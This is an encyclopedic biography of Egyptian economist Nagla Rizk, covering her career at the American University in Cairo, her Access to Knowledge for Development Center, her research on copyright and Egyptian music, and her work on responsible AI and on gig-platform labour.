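# Nagla Rizk: economist at the American University in Cairo and founder of its Access to Knowledge for Development Center

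## Education and academic career

Nagla Rizk is an Egyptian economist who studies how knowledge, technology and data affect development and inequality in Egypt, the wider Middle East and North Africa, and the rest of Africa. She is Professor of Economics at the American University in Cairo (AUC), a private university. She took her first two degrees there, has taught there since 1997, and founded its Access to Knowledge for Development Center (A2K4D) in 2010. AUC's profile of her, *Nagla Rizk*, gives her field as the economics of knowledge, technology and development, and calls it "novel to Egypt and the region".

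### The economics of knowledge

Economists call a good non-rival if any number of people can use it at once without leaving less for others. Songs, proofs and software are non-rival, but a loaf of bread is not, because once one person eats it, nobody else can. The first copy of a non-rival good may cost a great deal to make, but further copies cost little, and almost nothing online.

Once a work exists, any price above the cost of one more copy excludes people it would cost nothing to serve. But if the price falls to that cost, the author earns nothing to cover the first copy and may not make it. Intellectual property (IP), the body of legal rights over creations and inventions, is the usual compromise. Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy and sell their works, in most countries until at least fifty years after their death. A patent gives an inventor control over an invention,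 usually for twenty years from filing. The holder of either right can charge more than a copy costs, which pays the creator but excludes some users.

Suppose a textbook costs $100,000 to write and nothing to copy. Ten thousand readers would pay up to $20 for it, and another thirty thousand would pay up to $4. A publisher with an exclusive right that must charge everyone the same price would earn $200,000 at $20 or $160,000 at $4, so it charges $20. The thirty thousand poorer readers go without a book that was worth $120,000 to them in total. Without an exclusive right, rival copiers drive the price towards zero and the publisher loses its $100,000. Yet a price of $4 would have covered the cost of writing with $60,000 to spare. So the practical dispute is more about how long exclusive rights last, how much they cover and whom the law exempts than about whether they should exist.

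The balance can look worse from a poorer country. More of its readers are priced out, and where foreign companies hold the rights, the profits go abroad. People also build new knowledge on what they have learned, so a student who cannot get a textbook may never write one. But poorer countries have their own musicians, programmers and publishers, who may also lose income if protection is weak. How much work is made only because of exclusive rights is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between industries.

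Access to knowledge (A2K) is a research and policy movement that formed around these problems in the mid-2000s. Its supporters ask how IP and other rules could let more people both use and produce knowledge. They favour, for example, wider exceptions for teaching and research, licences that permit free copying, and open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. Rizk came to the subject with an economist's interest in how creators earn a living. According to her profile on the website of CopyrightX, a Harvard copyright course that she teaches in Cairo, she focuses on IP and on business models in the creative industries, media and software.

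### Degrees and posts at AUC

Rizk entered the American University in Cairo (AUC) as an economics undergraduate in 1979. The *Faculty Register* in AUC's 2005 catalogue dates her BA to 1983, her MA to 1987 and her PhD, from McMaster University in Canada, to 1995. She took the BA with highest honours, according to AUC's *Distinguished Alumni Recognized at Awards Ceremony* (2018), and also worked at the university as a teaching assistant, research assistant and fellow.

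Neither the register nor her later profiles give the title or subject of her doctoral thesis, so it is unclear whether she was already working on technology in the early 1990s or came to it later. Rabie (2022) reports in *Celebrating 25 Years of Professor Nagla Rizk at AUC School of Business* that Rizk, at a celebration of her career in September 2022, recalled keeping in close contact with the economics department in Cairo while she was in Canada. She singled out Adel Beshai, William Mikhail and the economist and social critic Galal Amin among the people she had studied and worked with in the department.

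The American University in Cairo register lists 1997 beside Rizk's name, where it gives each teacher's year of appointment. The 2022 celebration supports that date, since the business school was marking her silver jubilee. Rizk also remarked there that she had been part of one third of the department's history, and the department turned seventy-five that year. The date therefore looks secure. None of her profiles records what she did in the two years between her doctorate and the appointment.

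Rizk chaired AUC's Department of Economics from 2004 to 2006 and was a tenured associate professor by 2005. The department is part of the business school, now the Onsi Sawiris School of Business. In 2010, the year she started A2K4D, she became the school's associate dean for graduate studies and research, a post she held until 2013. From 2013 to 2015 she sat on an advisory council to Lisa Anderson, then AUC's president. She received the business school's Excellence in Service Award in spring 2011, according to a caption in American University in Cairo's *Photos*, and the university's Distinguished Alumni Faculty Service Award in July 2018.

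Her promotion to full professor is harder to date, but it falls between 2010 and 2018, perhaps by 2013. *Nagla Rizk*, a profile by the Egyptian women's research organisation Women and Memory Forum, describes her as both associate professor and associate dean, which dates the text to between 2010 and 2013. Its heading, however, already reads "Professor of Economics". The American University in Cairo's undated *Find an Expert* also lists her as an associate professor. The University of Ottawa called her Professor of Economics when it announced a lecture that she probably gave in October 2013, but notices of guest lectures can be imprecise about rank. AUC was using the title by July 2018.

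Her early publications present a similar difficulty. The list kept by the Women and Memory Forum begins in 2009 with the *Arab Knowledge Report*, which she wrote with four co-authors for the Al Maktoum Foundation and the United Nations Development Programme. Three items from 2010 follow:

- *Access to Knowledge in Egypt*, a book on IP, innovation and development that she edited with Lea Shaver
- her own chapter in that book, on economic, global and local perspectives
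- an article in the *Journal of World Intellectual Property* on business models and copyright in Egypt's alternative music scene

No earlier publications appear there or in her other profiles. She had probably published before then, since AUC had given her tenure by 2005 and universities seldom tenure someone who has not published. Without those first papers or her thesis, the best evidence of when she turned from general economics to technology comes from her teaching.

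### The courses

Rabie credits Rizk with developing several courses for the economics curriculum. One of them, Undergraduate Econometrics, covers the statistical methods economists use to estimate relationships and test claims. It has no particular connection with technology, so her teaching was not confined to her specialism. Rabie does not say when Rizk developed the course.

Photo captions from the American University in Cairo show that the class The Digital Economy: Information Technology and Economics was running in spring 2005. In one of the two photos, the students appear with Dale Jorgenson, a Harvard economist who was then a distinguished visiting professor. Jorgenson was an apt guest because he was known for measuring how much information technology had contributed to American economic growth. The subject of the class follows from the costs described above. A firm whose product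 costs nothing to copy cannot price it as a baker prices bread, so it has to earn its income from advertising, subscriptions, paid support or something else.

Rizk was already interested in digital technology in spring 2005, when she was chairing the department. This was five years before she founded A2K4D and four years before the earliest work on the Women and Memory Forum's list. *Nagla Rizk*, a profile by the Tahrir Institute for Middle East Policy (TIMEP), mentions that she was also research adviser to an Egyptian ministry's project on e-readiness, meaning how well prepared a country is to use digital networks. The profile doesn't date this role, so it is not evidence that her interest began before 2005.

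Rizk's next course, CopyrightX: The Economics of Copyright and Creativity, dealt directly with copyright. It is AUC's version of a course that Harvard Law School runs with partner institutions in other countries, and students who complete it in Cairo receive a certificate from Harvard. AUC described the course as new in July 2018, but it said the same of The Digital Economy, which was at least thirteen years old by then, so CopyrightX may also have started earlier. Copyright is ordinarily a subject for law students, but Rizk offered it in an economics department as a question about what leads people to create.

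By March 2026 she had also taught Feminist AI: Technology, Gender and Development. Feminist AI seeks to find and remove inequalities of gender, and related ones such as class, in data, algorithms and how people use them. *Redesigning the Algorithm* (Carver, 2026), an article on AUC's news site, gives one example of work from the course, in which two male students researched why financial technology needs feminist AI principles. Rizk found this "really fulfilling". In *Balancing Bias in Feminist AI* (Carver, 2026), written for the university's magazine, she credited the course with giving students "a different perspective on using technology". This is a teacher's impression of her own class, reported in her employer's publications, and one student project is limited evidence. The example is still useful because the students applied the idea to lending and payments, which people don't usually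 associate with gender.

The questions behind these courses changed. Copyright concerns who may use a work and at what price, while feminist AI concerns whom the data describe and who designs the systems that learn from them. A person can have free access to a system that still works badly for her. Rizk kept her earlier interest in copyright, and MEA-INDL's *Women, AI and Work in the ME & Africa* (2025), the notice for a conference talk that November, lists it among her research subjects with AI, gender and platform work (paid work that an app or website assigns). She holds that teaching should start from theory and apply it to current problems through examples that students recognise, so one would expect her list of courses to grow with her research.

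### Visiting posts and present affiliations

Rizk has held visiting professorships at Columbia, Toronto and Yale Law School, and the University of Ottawa's law faculty made her a Distinguished Visiting Professor, according to the American University in Cairo's *Biography*. No profile gives dates for the first three posts, but AUC's July 2018 article mentions all three universities, so she had taught at each by then. The TIMEP profile, written after her term as associate dean, lists Yale and Toronto but not Columbia. Columbia may have come last, although an omission from a short biography is weak evidence. Her hosts at Yale and Ottawa were law faculties, where an economist who works on intellectual property will find many colleagues.

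The University of Ottawa called her a Distinguished Visiting Researcher when it announced her lecture, but her own profiles use "Professor" instead of "Researcher". The announcement gives the date as Tuesday 22 October without a year, which fits both 2013 and 2019. The earlier year is much more likely, because the announcement uses the name Berkman Center for the Harvard institute that became the Berkman Klein Center in 2016, and Rizk had given a talk with almost the same title in Istanbul in May 2013. In the lecture she argued that investment in information and communications technology is not enough to bring about development. Her examples were Arab countries that had built good networks but failed to create the conditions in which people could make use of them, above all by failing to protect civil liberties. This extends the economics of knowledge beyond copyright, since a network is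 of limited use even to people who can afford it if they cannot safely say or look up what they want.

Rizk's most recent profile, at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, lists her as Professor of Economics at AUC's Onsi Sawiris School of Business and founding director of both A2K4D and an observatory on responsible AI in the MENA region. It also mentions her work on the 2026 edition of an international index of responsible AI. Alongside her AUC post, she is a faculty associate of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and affiliate faculty for Harvard's CopyrightX. She is also an affiliated fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project, which has long been involved in the access to knowledge movement.

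The Yale fellowship may be the oldest of these, since the Women and Memory Forum's profile from her years as associate dean mentions it but not Harvard. The Ottawa announcement, probably from October 2013, mentions both. According to the University of Ottawa's *Nagla Rizk*, she is also an associate member of its Centre for Law, Technology and Society and co-lead of Open AIR, a research network on innovation in Africa. AUC did not list the Ottawa membership among her affiliations in 2018, so it probably began later.

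## The Access to Knowledge for Development Center and its networks

### From research group to centre

A2K4D began as a book project. Rizk recalls in *Message from the Director* that in September 2007 she gathered scholars from AUC and people from Egyptian civil society to work on intellectual property with the Information Society Project at Yale Law School. The Yale group already had a series in mind. Its director, the constitutional lawyer Jack Balkin, writes in the foreword to Rizk and Shaver's *Access to Knowledge in Egypt* (2010) that his colleagues began studying access to knowledge in 2004. The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, then commissioned them to examine it in developing countries with local scholars. The first volume, on Brazil, came out in September 2008, and the second was on Egypt. Rizk led the Egyptian team and edited the book with Lea Shaver, a legal scholar who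 directed Yale's research programme on the subject.

Also in September 2008, Rizk and partners from Brazil, China, India, South Africa and the United States launched the Access to Knowledge Global Academy, a research network that promotes openness and studies what a more balanced IP system could do for development. A2K4D officially opened in February 2010 as part of AUC's School of Business, with the book team at its core. The school's dean, Sherif Kamel, had written one of the book's chapters. Rizk says the centre's purpose is to fill a gap in research on knowledge and development in Egypt and the Arab world.

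### The argument of *Access to Knowledge in Egypt*

Rizk and Shaver disputed what they saw as the conventional view in Egypt, that IP is a matter for the police and the courts. On that view, TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's 1994 treaty on IP, has already set the right level of protection, and the only open question is how to stop piracy. But TRIPS sets only minimum standards, so a country that follows it without further thought may protect IP too much.

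Rizk and Shaver argue that overly strict IP law can reduce both efficiency and equality, whereas economists often assume that a society must give up some efficiency to get more equality. They argue this partly because exclusive rights, as described earlier, price out readers and hold back people who would have built on what they read.

Rizk and Shaver expect the harm to be greater in developing countries like Egypt, because these countries import most of their knowledge goods and their small markets often already have few competing firms. They concede that exclusive rights can encourage invention, but say other incentives exist and sometimes work better. They want lawmakers to fit IP rules to a country's needs, as they would a tax, and to coordinate those rules with policy on trade, health, education and technology.

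Rizk and Shaver picture Egypt as a pyramid. Diplomats at the top have pressed for IP rules that suit poorer countries. Domestic policymakers in the middle assume that strong protection is right, sometimes on religious grounds. People at the base copy music and software with little regard for the law. Rizk and Shaver conclude that ordinary Egyptians' practice may be closer to the country's position abroad than its domestic policy is.

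The base of the pyramid also complicates Rizk and Shaver's case. If most listeners ignore copyright, a law that is strict on paper excludes fewer of them than the textbook example in the previous section suggests. They point out that weak enforcement leaves people to choose between an expensive original and an illegal copy, which is a poor choice even for those who take the copy. Medicines fit the argument better, because a drug manufacturer cannot ignore a patent as easily as a listener can ignore copyright.

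Hossam Bahgat, founder of the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, and Rebecca Wright, a lawyer who had worked there, wrote the chapter on medicines. They describe how richer countries and multinational drug companies apply pressure through trade agreements and lawsuits against health authorities and local makers of generic drugs. They want a national policy that starts from the right to health, and list what researchers still need to find out, including which drug patents Egypt had granted since 2005.

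Ahmed Abdel Latif, a former Egyptian diplomat whom many credit with naming the access to knowledge movement, describes Egypt's role in international IP policy. Egypt was one of fourteen countries behind the Development Agenda, a campaign to make the World Intellectual Property Organization treat IP protection as a means to development instead of an end in itself. The organisation's general assembly approved 45 recommendations in 2007. Abdel Latif followed IP negotiations in Geneva from 2000 to 2004 and helped to launch the campaign, so he knows it from the inside and may be sympathetic to it. He urges the Egyptian government to adopt access to knowledge as an explicit aim at home too.

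The other chapters concern particular industries and programmes. Rizk wrote one on music and another, with the computer scientist Sherif El-Kassas, on open-source software. She and El-Kassas interviewed people in business, universities, non-governmental organisations and government, and concluded that Egypt would gain from a healthy open-source sector alongside firms that sell closed software, partly because so little Arabic material was available digitally. Kamel reviewed the government's technology projects since the 1990s and found both successes and failures.

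Rizk writes that scholars in Egypt and abroad reviewed her and Shaver's book well, but she cites no review. AUC's web page for the book carries six comments by well-known scholars of intellectual property, internet law and politics, all written as endorsements before publication. One is by Yochai Benkler of Harvard, whom the editors thank in the book for his guidance as its ideas took shape. The comments are evidence that leading people in the field valued the project, but they are not independent criticism. The publisher released the book free online under a licence that allows non-commercial copying and adaptation.

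### Staff, meetings and money

A2K4D's *Team Bios*, which dates from autumn 2022 or later, lists ten people. Rizk directs the centre, and two associate directors for research work under her. Nagham ElHoussamy, who covers the Middle East and Africa, joined in June 2012 and had previously been an economic researcher at Egypt's finance ministry. Nadine Weheba, who covers the "Global North and South", studies the political economy of information technology, the sharing economy and AI. The rest are an administrator, a communications consultant and five researchers and assistants, including an anthropologist and an urban planner. Of the ten, only Rizk is credited as an author or research associate in the 2010 book. The centre therefore depends on its founder for continuity, though ElHoussamy has been there for most of its existence.

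The centre holds a public workshop every year. Its fourteenth-anniversary workshop, on 4 February 2024, brought project partners from Lebanon, Jordan, Morocco, Tunisia and Palestine to AUC's campus in central Cairo, according to A2K4D's *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Platform Work* (2024). Academics, policymakers, students and people from civil society also came. Between workshops, the staff hold webinars and meetings on single projects. One in December 2023 was on digital work, and the A2K4D website lists the Ford Foundation as its funder.

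Outside grants pay for much of the research. Besides the Ford Foundation, the centre has worked with the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, on women in Egypt's informal digital economy, according to the American University in Cairo's *Access to Knowledge for Development* (2025). The largest documented sums come from Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in developing countries. IDRC's *Governing responsible artificial intelligence and data* records a grant of CAD 1,749,700 over 30 months, and its *MENA AI Observatory* records one of CAD 1,199,000 over 36 months. These totals cover whole projects, so partners in other countries may receive a share.

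According to AUC, Rizk had brought in over $3 million in grants and gifts by 2022. This probably excludes the smaller IDRC grant, which supports an observatory her team launched later. The funding is evidence that funders have repeatedly trusted the centre, but it does not measure the effect of its research.

### The research networks

A2K4D does much of its work as the regional branch of larger networks. Open African Innovation Research (Open AIR), which studies how people in Africa create and share knowledge, is probably its longest-running partnership after the Global Academy. Weheba's research for Open AIR includes alternative measures of innovation, which are useful because patent counts miss inventors who never file for a patent. Rizk co-leads the network and leads its North African hub, according to the Berkman Klein Center. ElHoussamy has served as the hub's coordinator.

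Rizk also founded the MENA node of Open Data for Development, a network for open data, which anyone may obtain, use and share. Open AIR dates A2K4D's work on data for development to 2015, and her later survey of open data in the region is part of the same research. The node extends her earlier interest in copyright, since a government can exclude people by withholding statistics as effectively as a publisher can by charging too much.

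Her work with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center in 2015 and 2016 was more about politics than economics. It dealt with the "networked public sphere", the online spaces where citizens debate and organise. This subject follows from her argument in Ottawa that good networks do little for development where people cannot use them freely. In April 2015 Rizk took part in a round table on social mobilisation after the Arab revolutions, which Rob Faris moderated. Another speaker, Lina Attalah, had been a research associate on the Egypt book. In March 2016 the Berkman Klein Center published *Mobilization for Change*, a series of reports on how these online spaces had advanced civic participation and collective action in Arab countries. Rizk's profile there includes the series but does not specify her contribution.

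Rizk's hub for the Feminist AI Research Network is better documented. In February 2023 it invited proposals for algorithmic decision systems, software that makes or supports decisions such as who should receive a benefit. The aim, according to A2K4D's *Events*, was to make social protection in the region fairer and more inclusive. That July the hub held an online workshop based on a course that the organisation Women at the Table had developed with a Swiss technical university and a United Nations human rights officer. The workshop included an introduction to human rights, followed by research talks by Rizk and Marwa Soudi, a doctoral candidate at Tallinn University in Estonia, and ended with a coding exercise that applied human rights principles to software.

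Carver reports that the wider network has since taken the name Catalyzing Inclusive AI Research Network, with IDRC's support. Rizk also leads its MENA hub, which still works from feminist principles.

Carver describes two of the projects the hub supports. In one, researchers are developing Arabic feminist datasets as part of a larger study of bias in how computers process English and Arabic. Arabic marks gender in many verbs and adjectives where English does not, so researchers cannot simply translate an English test of bias. The other is an AI tutoring system for community schools in Upper Egypt, the poorer south of the country, where girls do not get the same schooling as boys. It is meant to help those who teach mathematics in Arabic to girls of different ages.

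The tutoring project has produced at least one research paper, which Soudi presented in a webinar in March 2024. She discussed the possible benefits of such a system and the difficulty of running it in schools with few resources. Neither A2K4D nor Carver mentions a classroom trial or any change in the girls' mathematics performance. Carver does not give the size of the Arabic datasets or any finding about bias. Both projects have a clear rationale, but neither had a reported result as of March 2026. The obvious test of the tutor would be to compare classes that use it with similar classes that do not.

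### The MENA Observatory on Responsible AI

The centre's flagship project is now the MENA Observatory on Responsible AI, an online platform with a staff and a programme of events. Responsible AI means AI built and used under principles such as fairness, privacy, transparency and human oversight. According to Open AIR, the observatory's mission is to inform, influence and monitor policy and practice in the region, and to connect the researchers, officials, companies and campaigners who work on AI there.

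Sources differ on when the observatory began. The American University in Cairo and Civic Tech Field Guide's *MENA Observatory on Responsible AI* give 2023, while Open AIR gives February 2024. February 2024 is the better date for the public launch, because A2K4D announced it in its report on the anniversary workshop of 4 February 2024, adding that the team had been developing the platform for the past few years. The 2023 date probably refers to the start of work under the larger IDRC grant. Rizk still called the observatory forthcoming in March 2024, perhaps because the platform was unfinished. The launch report mostly describes what the observatory will do.

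The larger IDRC grant covers Egypt, Jordan, Lebanon, Palestine and Tunisia. IDRC justified it on the grounds that data in the region was scarce, people working on AI lacked contact with each other, and policy made weak use of evidence. The smaller grant, worth about CAD 400,000 a year, is for the observatory itself. IDRC expects it to study responsible AI in depth, make the findings usable for policymakers and the public, and build a regional network.

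The observatory's main resource is an interactive database, in Arabic and English, of research by scholars from the region. It addresses an access problem that copyright reform would not solve, since a paper may be free to read but hard to find or in a language the reader does not know. According to A2K4D's *About the Center*, the observatory has also run webinars with its African counterpart, the African Observatory on Responsible AI, on topics including the African Union's AI strategy. Its staff represented the observatory at two meetings on AI between the African Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in Paris in March 2024 and in Cairo that November.

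The Paris Peace Forum, a French non-profit organisation, chose the observatory as one of 50 projects to be presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. There were 770 submissions from 111 countries, according to the American University in Cairo's *A2K4D’s MENA Observatory on Responsible AI Pioneers Ethical AI in the Region* (2025). Rizk used the occasion to tell the television channel France 24 Arabic that the region needed suitable language models and local datasets.

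AUC overstates the selection's significance by treating it as a reflection of the observatory's effectiveness. Paris Peace Forum's *MENA Observatory on Responsible AI* (2025) lists webinars, publications, videos and conference appearances as achievements, but no changes in anyone else's conduct. IRCAI's *MENA AI Observatory* (2025), an entry in a directory run by an AI research centre under UNESCO's auspices, classes the project as "early stage" and lists funding, publicity and mentoring among its needs. This description seems fairer, since the platform was then about a year old.

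### The Responsible AI Cup

In October 2025 the observatory launched the Responsible AI Cup, a competition for start-ups and small and medium-sized firms that build or use AI. The hub had already worked with such firms. In May 2024 it hosted a workshop where Soudi presented a tool to help them evaluate their own AI systems, according to A2K4D's *Towards a Responsible AI Tool for SMEs* (2024). Small firms usually cannot hire lawyers and specialists to check a system for bias or leaks of personal data, as large companies can, so they need both training and a reason to spend time on the problem.

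The competition drew 41 entries, which judges assessed on nine criteria. The American University in Cairo's *A2K4D Hosts the Inaugural Responsible AI Cup Awards Ceremony* (2026) lists eight of the criteria, including privacy, safety, accountability and human oversight. The ninth was probably environmental impact, which is on the list for the following edition. Five finalists, Rology, Cloudilic, AgriCan, Cluster and Zaher AI, presented their products at the ceremony on 18 January 2026. The top three received money from A2K4D, and the other two received honorary awards.

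Egypt's Ministry of Communications and Information Technology was the competition's patron. Its adviser Hoda Baraka, who leads national work on AI, gave the keynote speech and sat on the judging panel, according to EgyptInnovate's *MCIT Spotlights Efforts to Empower Youth, Support Startups, Advance AI Governance*. The ministry's involvement brings the observatory close to the officials it hopes to influence. It may also make it harder for the observatory to monitor AI policy, which requires a willingness to criticise the ministry that makes it.

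The Cup has shown that some Egyptian firms will compete on responsible AI, but not yet that competing makes them more responsible, since firms already careful with data had the best reason to enter. The ministry is sponsoring a second edition, with prizes of $4,000, $3,000 and $2,000, an application deadline of 10 September and a closing ceremony set for 24 November 2026, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Egypt Launches Second Responsible AI Competition with $4,000 Top Prize*. Shortlisted firms now have to complete a detailed self-assessment. The organisers could find out whether anything had changed by asking those firms the same questions a year later and checking the answers.

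## Surveys and interviews on music and platform work

### Why copying may help musicians

Rizk's earliest documented fieldwork was on the music business. For *Stories from Egypt's Music Industry* (2010), her chapter in *Access to Knowledge in Egypt*, she interviewed musicians, label managers, venue directors and others, many of them in 2007. Her journal article *Notes from Egypt's Alternative Music Scene* (2010) is about independent musicians, who work outside the big labels. Egypt had no public statistics on music sales or revenues, so many of her figures are estimates from people in the trade.

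At the time, a legal CD of Arabic music cost 35 to 50 Egyptian pounds (about $6 to $9), and a pirated copy sold on the street cost less than a tenth of that. The International Intellectual Property Alliance, which represents American copyright industries, estimated that illegal copies made up 60% of music distribution in Egypt. Rizk points out that the alliance has an agenda, but thinks its picture fits what one sees in Cairo.

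Concerts are different because a venue can turn away anyone without a ticket, so a band can charge for a performance even if nobody enforces copyright. If it earns most of its money from concerts, free recordings can advertise them, and strict enforcement might lose the band listeners while adding little to its sales. Rizk calls this a de facto commons, because people share the music in practice and nobody planned the system. She compares it to tecnobrega, a Brazilian style whose musicians let street vendors sell cheap discs and earn their living from shows. She concludes that Egypt should fit its copyright policy to such practices instead of importing the strictest rules.

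Her evidence on income comes mainly from two cases. In one, a label paid a pop star, whom she does not name, $5 million for a three-year contract, or about $1.67 million a year. Rizk estimated the star's income from weddings and parties at $7.88 million, using a booking agent's figure for the fee and an accompanying musician's estimate of how often the star performed. She concluded that live work paid 4.7 times as much as recordings. But she describes the $7.88 million as a total for the same three years, and she divided it by only one year of recording income. Over the full three years the ratio would be about 1.6. Either she meant the live figure to be annual, or the published ratio is three times too high. Live work paid more than recordings on either reading.

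Her other case is Iftikasat, a leading independent band. With its leader's help, she estimated that it earned $4,800 a year from concerts and $360 from its only CD, a ratio of 13.3. The ratio is high mainly because the CD earned so little, and $4,800 is not much for a whole band. Balata, who manages a Cairo studio for independent musicians, agrees in Norient's *Economic Dance Music* that most Egyptian musicians depend on live shows, but she estimates that fewer than 15% of about 200 bands can make a living from them.

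These incomes also don't show that copyright is unimportant. Musicians would earn little from recordings whether copying were harmless promotion or had destroyed a market that once paid them. The manager of a distribution firm told Rizk that sales of Arabic CDs had fallen to 5,000, from 200,000 in the late 1990s, and blamed illegal copying. Rizk didn't measure what musicians would earn if people copied less, or whether people who copy a song go on to buy tickets, and one would need to know both to choose between these explanations.

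Part of the income that made copyright seem unnecessary came from concerts that depended on corporate sponsors. Al Sawy Cultural Center, the best-known venue for independent bands, let them use its stage and equipment for free and usually split ticket sales with them equally. Tickets cost only 10 to 25 pounds. Sponsors covered half of the centre's expenses and decided each year whether to continue.

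### The 2012 music survey

Rizk asked many more people similar questions for *From De Facto Commons to Digital Commons?*, a chapter in *Innovation & Intellectual Property* (2014), which de Beer, Armstrong and colleagues published. In March and April 2012 her team surveyed 600 consumers of independent music in Cairo. It also interviewed 38 people from the industry, including 24 musicians, although Rizk had hoped for 60. IDRC and Germany's development ministry funded the wider project.

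The team recruited consumers at concert halls, galleries and other arts venues because they were easier to find there than by going door to door. It chose musicians who had many views on YouTube or often played at the main venues. The questions covered what people knew about copyright, how they obtained music, what they spent and how they thought musicians should earn money.

Almost all the consumers (96%) downloaded music, but only about 1% paid for it. Nearly all knew that cheap street CDs were pirated, yet most assumed that anything online was free and legal. Rizk had not expected this difference between discs and files. On average, consumers spent 96 pounds a month on concerts and 14 on recordings.

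The musicians cared little about copyright. None named it as a main obstacle to their work, and only two of the 24 thought reforming it mattered. Half earned at least 50% of their music income from live performances, and 14 earned nothing from recordings. None said they made music mainly for money. But only nine said they did not mind people sharing their music for free, which is weak support for the idea that musicians welcome copying. Ten made most of their money from other jobs, so their indifference to copyright may partly reflect how little they expected to earn from music.

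The team recruited consumers at a concert venue, which also affects the results. People there are likely to spend more on concerts than other music fans do, so the sevenfold difference in spending is weak evidence about Egyptians in general. About three quarters of the sample were men, 70% were 24 or younger and 62% were students. All but one had internet access. Rizk reports most of these facts in an appendix and acknowledges that the sample was unusually well off.

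Only a third of these consumers had a bank account, and about 5% felt safe using a card online, so the 1% who paid for downloads can't be used to estimate how many would have paid if paying had been easy. Rizk also asked how much people would pay each month to reward musicians, and reports that 85% of consumers named a sum between 1 and 150 pounds. But the percentages in her chart match a total of 325 answers, not 600. She seems to have asked this only of people who had already said that musicians deserved payment, which probably left out those least willing to pay.

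Rizk recommended exploring a "digital commons", an online collection that a community creates and shares. Musicians would release recordings under Creative Commons licences, which let others copy a work on stated conditions. They would earn money from concerts, optional payments and physical CDs. This would legalise the copying that fans already do, so nobody would have to prosecute them.

Her respondents were less enthusiastic. None of them knew the term, and after the interviewers explained it, half the musicians did not want to develop such a model. They doubted that it could survive in Egypt and pointed out that people there did not buy music online. Two musicians favoured it, mainly because it could help them work together. Rizk replies that free recordings bundled with paid concerts would suit what musicians and fans already do. That is reasonable, but it is her own inference, and the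 survey did not test it. A trial in which some bands adopted the model would be better evidence. According to Hussein, in *Egypt's independent music scene*, Rizk returned to the subject in a later handbook chapter. That chapter also uses a sample of 600 Cairo consumers, apparently the same one, so it should not count as a second confirmation.

Streaming has since changed these consumers' options. In 2012 they could buy a track, which usually meant paying by card, or copy it for free. Services such as Spotify and Anghami now offer both free listening with advertisements and paid subscriptions, and they pay rights holders for both. The 1% figure is therefore a poor guide to what Egyptians pay today. Streaming also gives independent musicians a reason to care about copyright, since a service pays whoever controls the rights to a recording. Payments per play are small, so a band with a modest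 audience may still depend on concerts.

### Uber drivers and bonuses

A2K4D has also studied who drove for Uber in Egypt, and how and why they did so, according to Business Forward, a publication of AUC's business school. The study aimed partly to see how app-based work fitted into an economy short of jobs. Egypt had no official statistics on the size of its gig economy (Fairwork, 2022), so even a basic description of the drivers was useful.

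A study of current drivers tends to miss those who tried the job and quit, and its results can date quickly. Uber started in Egypt in 2014 with 12 drivers and had about 200,000 by 2020, according to Worldcrunch. Drivers then reported two years of sharply falling income. A driver who was content in Uber's early years may have answered differently later.

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, conducted a separate study of women drivers, which Rizk did not write. Uber supplied anonymised data, and IFC added survey results from more than 11,000 drivers and riders in six countries. In Egypt, 25% of the women drivers had previously been unemployed, according to Daily News Egypt's *25% of female Uber drivers were previously unemployed in Egypt*. This suggests that Uber brought some women into work, though some of them might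 have found another job anyway. Uber had an interest in the result, and outsiders could not easily check its data.

Women who become drivers do not necessarily earn as much per hour as men. Bonuses are one reason, and they connect this research with Rizk's teaching on feminist AI. In a hypothetical example, an app pays 50 pounds a trip and adds 600 pounds for anyone who completes 60 trips in a week. Two drivers each complete two trips an hour. The man drives for 40 hours, makes 80 trips and earns 4,600 pounds, or 115 an hour. The woman has to collect her children from school, so she can drive for only 25 hours. She makes 50 trips, misses the bonus and earns 2,500 pounds, or 100 an hour.

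The two drivers work equally fast, and the software doesn't need data on their sex, but the rule still pays women less on average if they do more of the care at home. A bonus for driving late in the evening could have the same effect. The company could instead spread the same 600 pounds over all 130 trips, which would add about 4.60 pounds to each and give both drivers the same hourly pay. It might reply that it needs drivers who work long hours, and that anyone who does so gets the bonus. To measure the gap in Cairo, researchers would need records of women's and men's pay and hours, which the companies hold.

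### Fairwork's ratings

Fairwork rates how digital platforms treat workers. The Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center coordinate it, and local teams do the research. Fairwork named Rizk as leader of the Egyptian team, which began desk research in January 2021 with Nadine Weheba and Khadiga Hassan of A2K4D.

Fairwork scores platforms on five principles, which cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a platform can earn the second only after earning the first. Researchers read contracts and policies, invite managers to give evidence and interview workers. The local team proposes scores, and reviewers from elsewhere in Fairwork score the same evidence independently. The company can then submit more evidence before publication. A missing point means only that Fairwork could not verify the standard, so a fair employer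 that refuses to cooperate may score badly.

In the 2021 ratings, Fairwork gave the home-services platform FilKhedma five points out of ten. Mrsool, which delivers goods, and Orcas, which offers tutoring, received four each, and the transport company Swvl received three. Talabat, Mongez and Uber received one each. Fairwork estimated that about 90% of Egypt's platform workers were Uber drivers, so an average across the seven companies would misrepresent the typical worker's conditions.

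The latest Egyptian ratings are for 2022/23, when Fairwork (2023) assessed ten platforms. Its main findings by standard were:

| Standard | Platforms with sufficient evidence, out of ten |
|---|---:|
| Pay at or above the minimum wage | 8 |
| Pay at or above a living wage | 1 |
| Adequate health and safety protection | 7 |
| Clear and accessible terms | 5 |
| A way to reach managers and appeal decisions | 5 |
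| An anti-discrimination policy | 4 |
| A collective voice for workers | 2 |

The minimum wage in these ratings was 2,400 pounds a month, or about 92 pounds a day for a six-day week. That was less than half of the 5,045 pounds a month that Fairwork considered a living wage. A courier told the news agency AFP in 2022 that after working nine or ten hours and paying for fuel, he might take home only 30 or 40 pounds, Daily Sabah reported. One man's account of a bad day does not contradict the finding on pay, but it shows that earnings on some days can be far below the average. Inflation rose from 8% in 2021 to more than 31% in January 2023, so the 2022 thresholds were out of date almost immediately.

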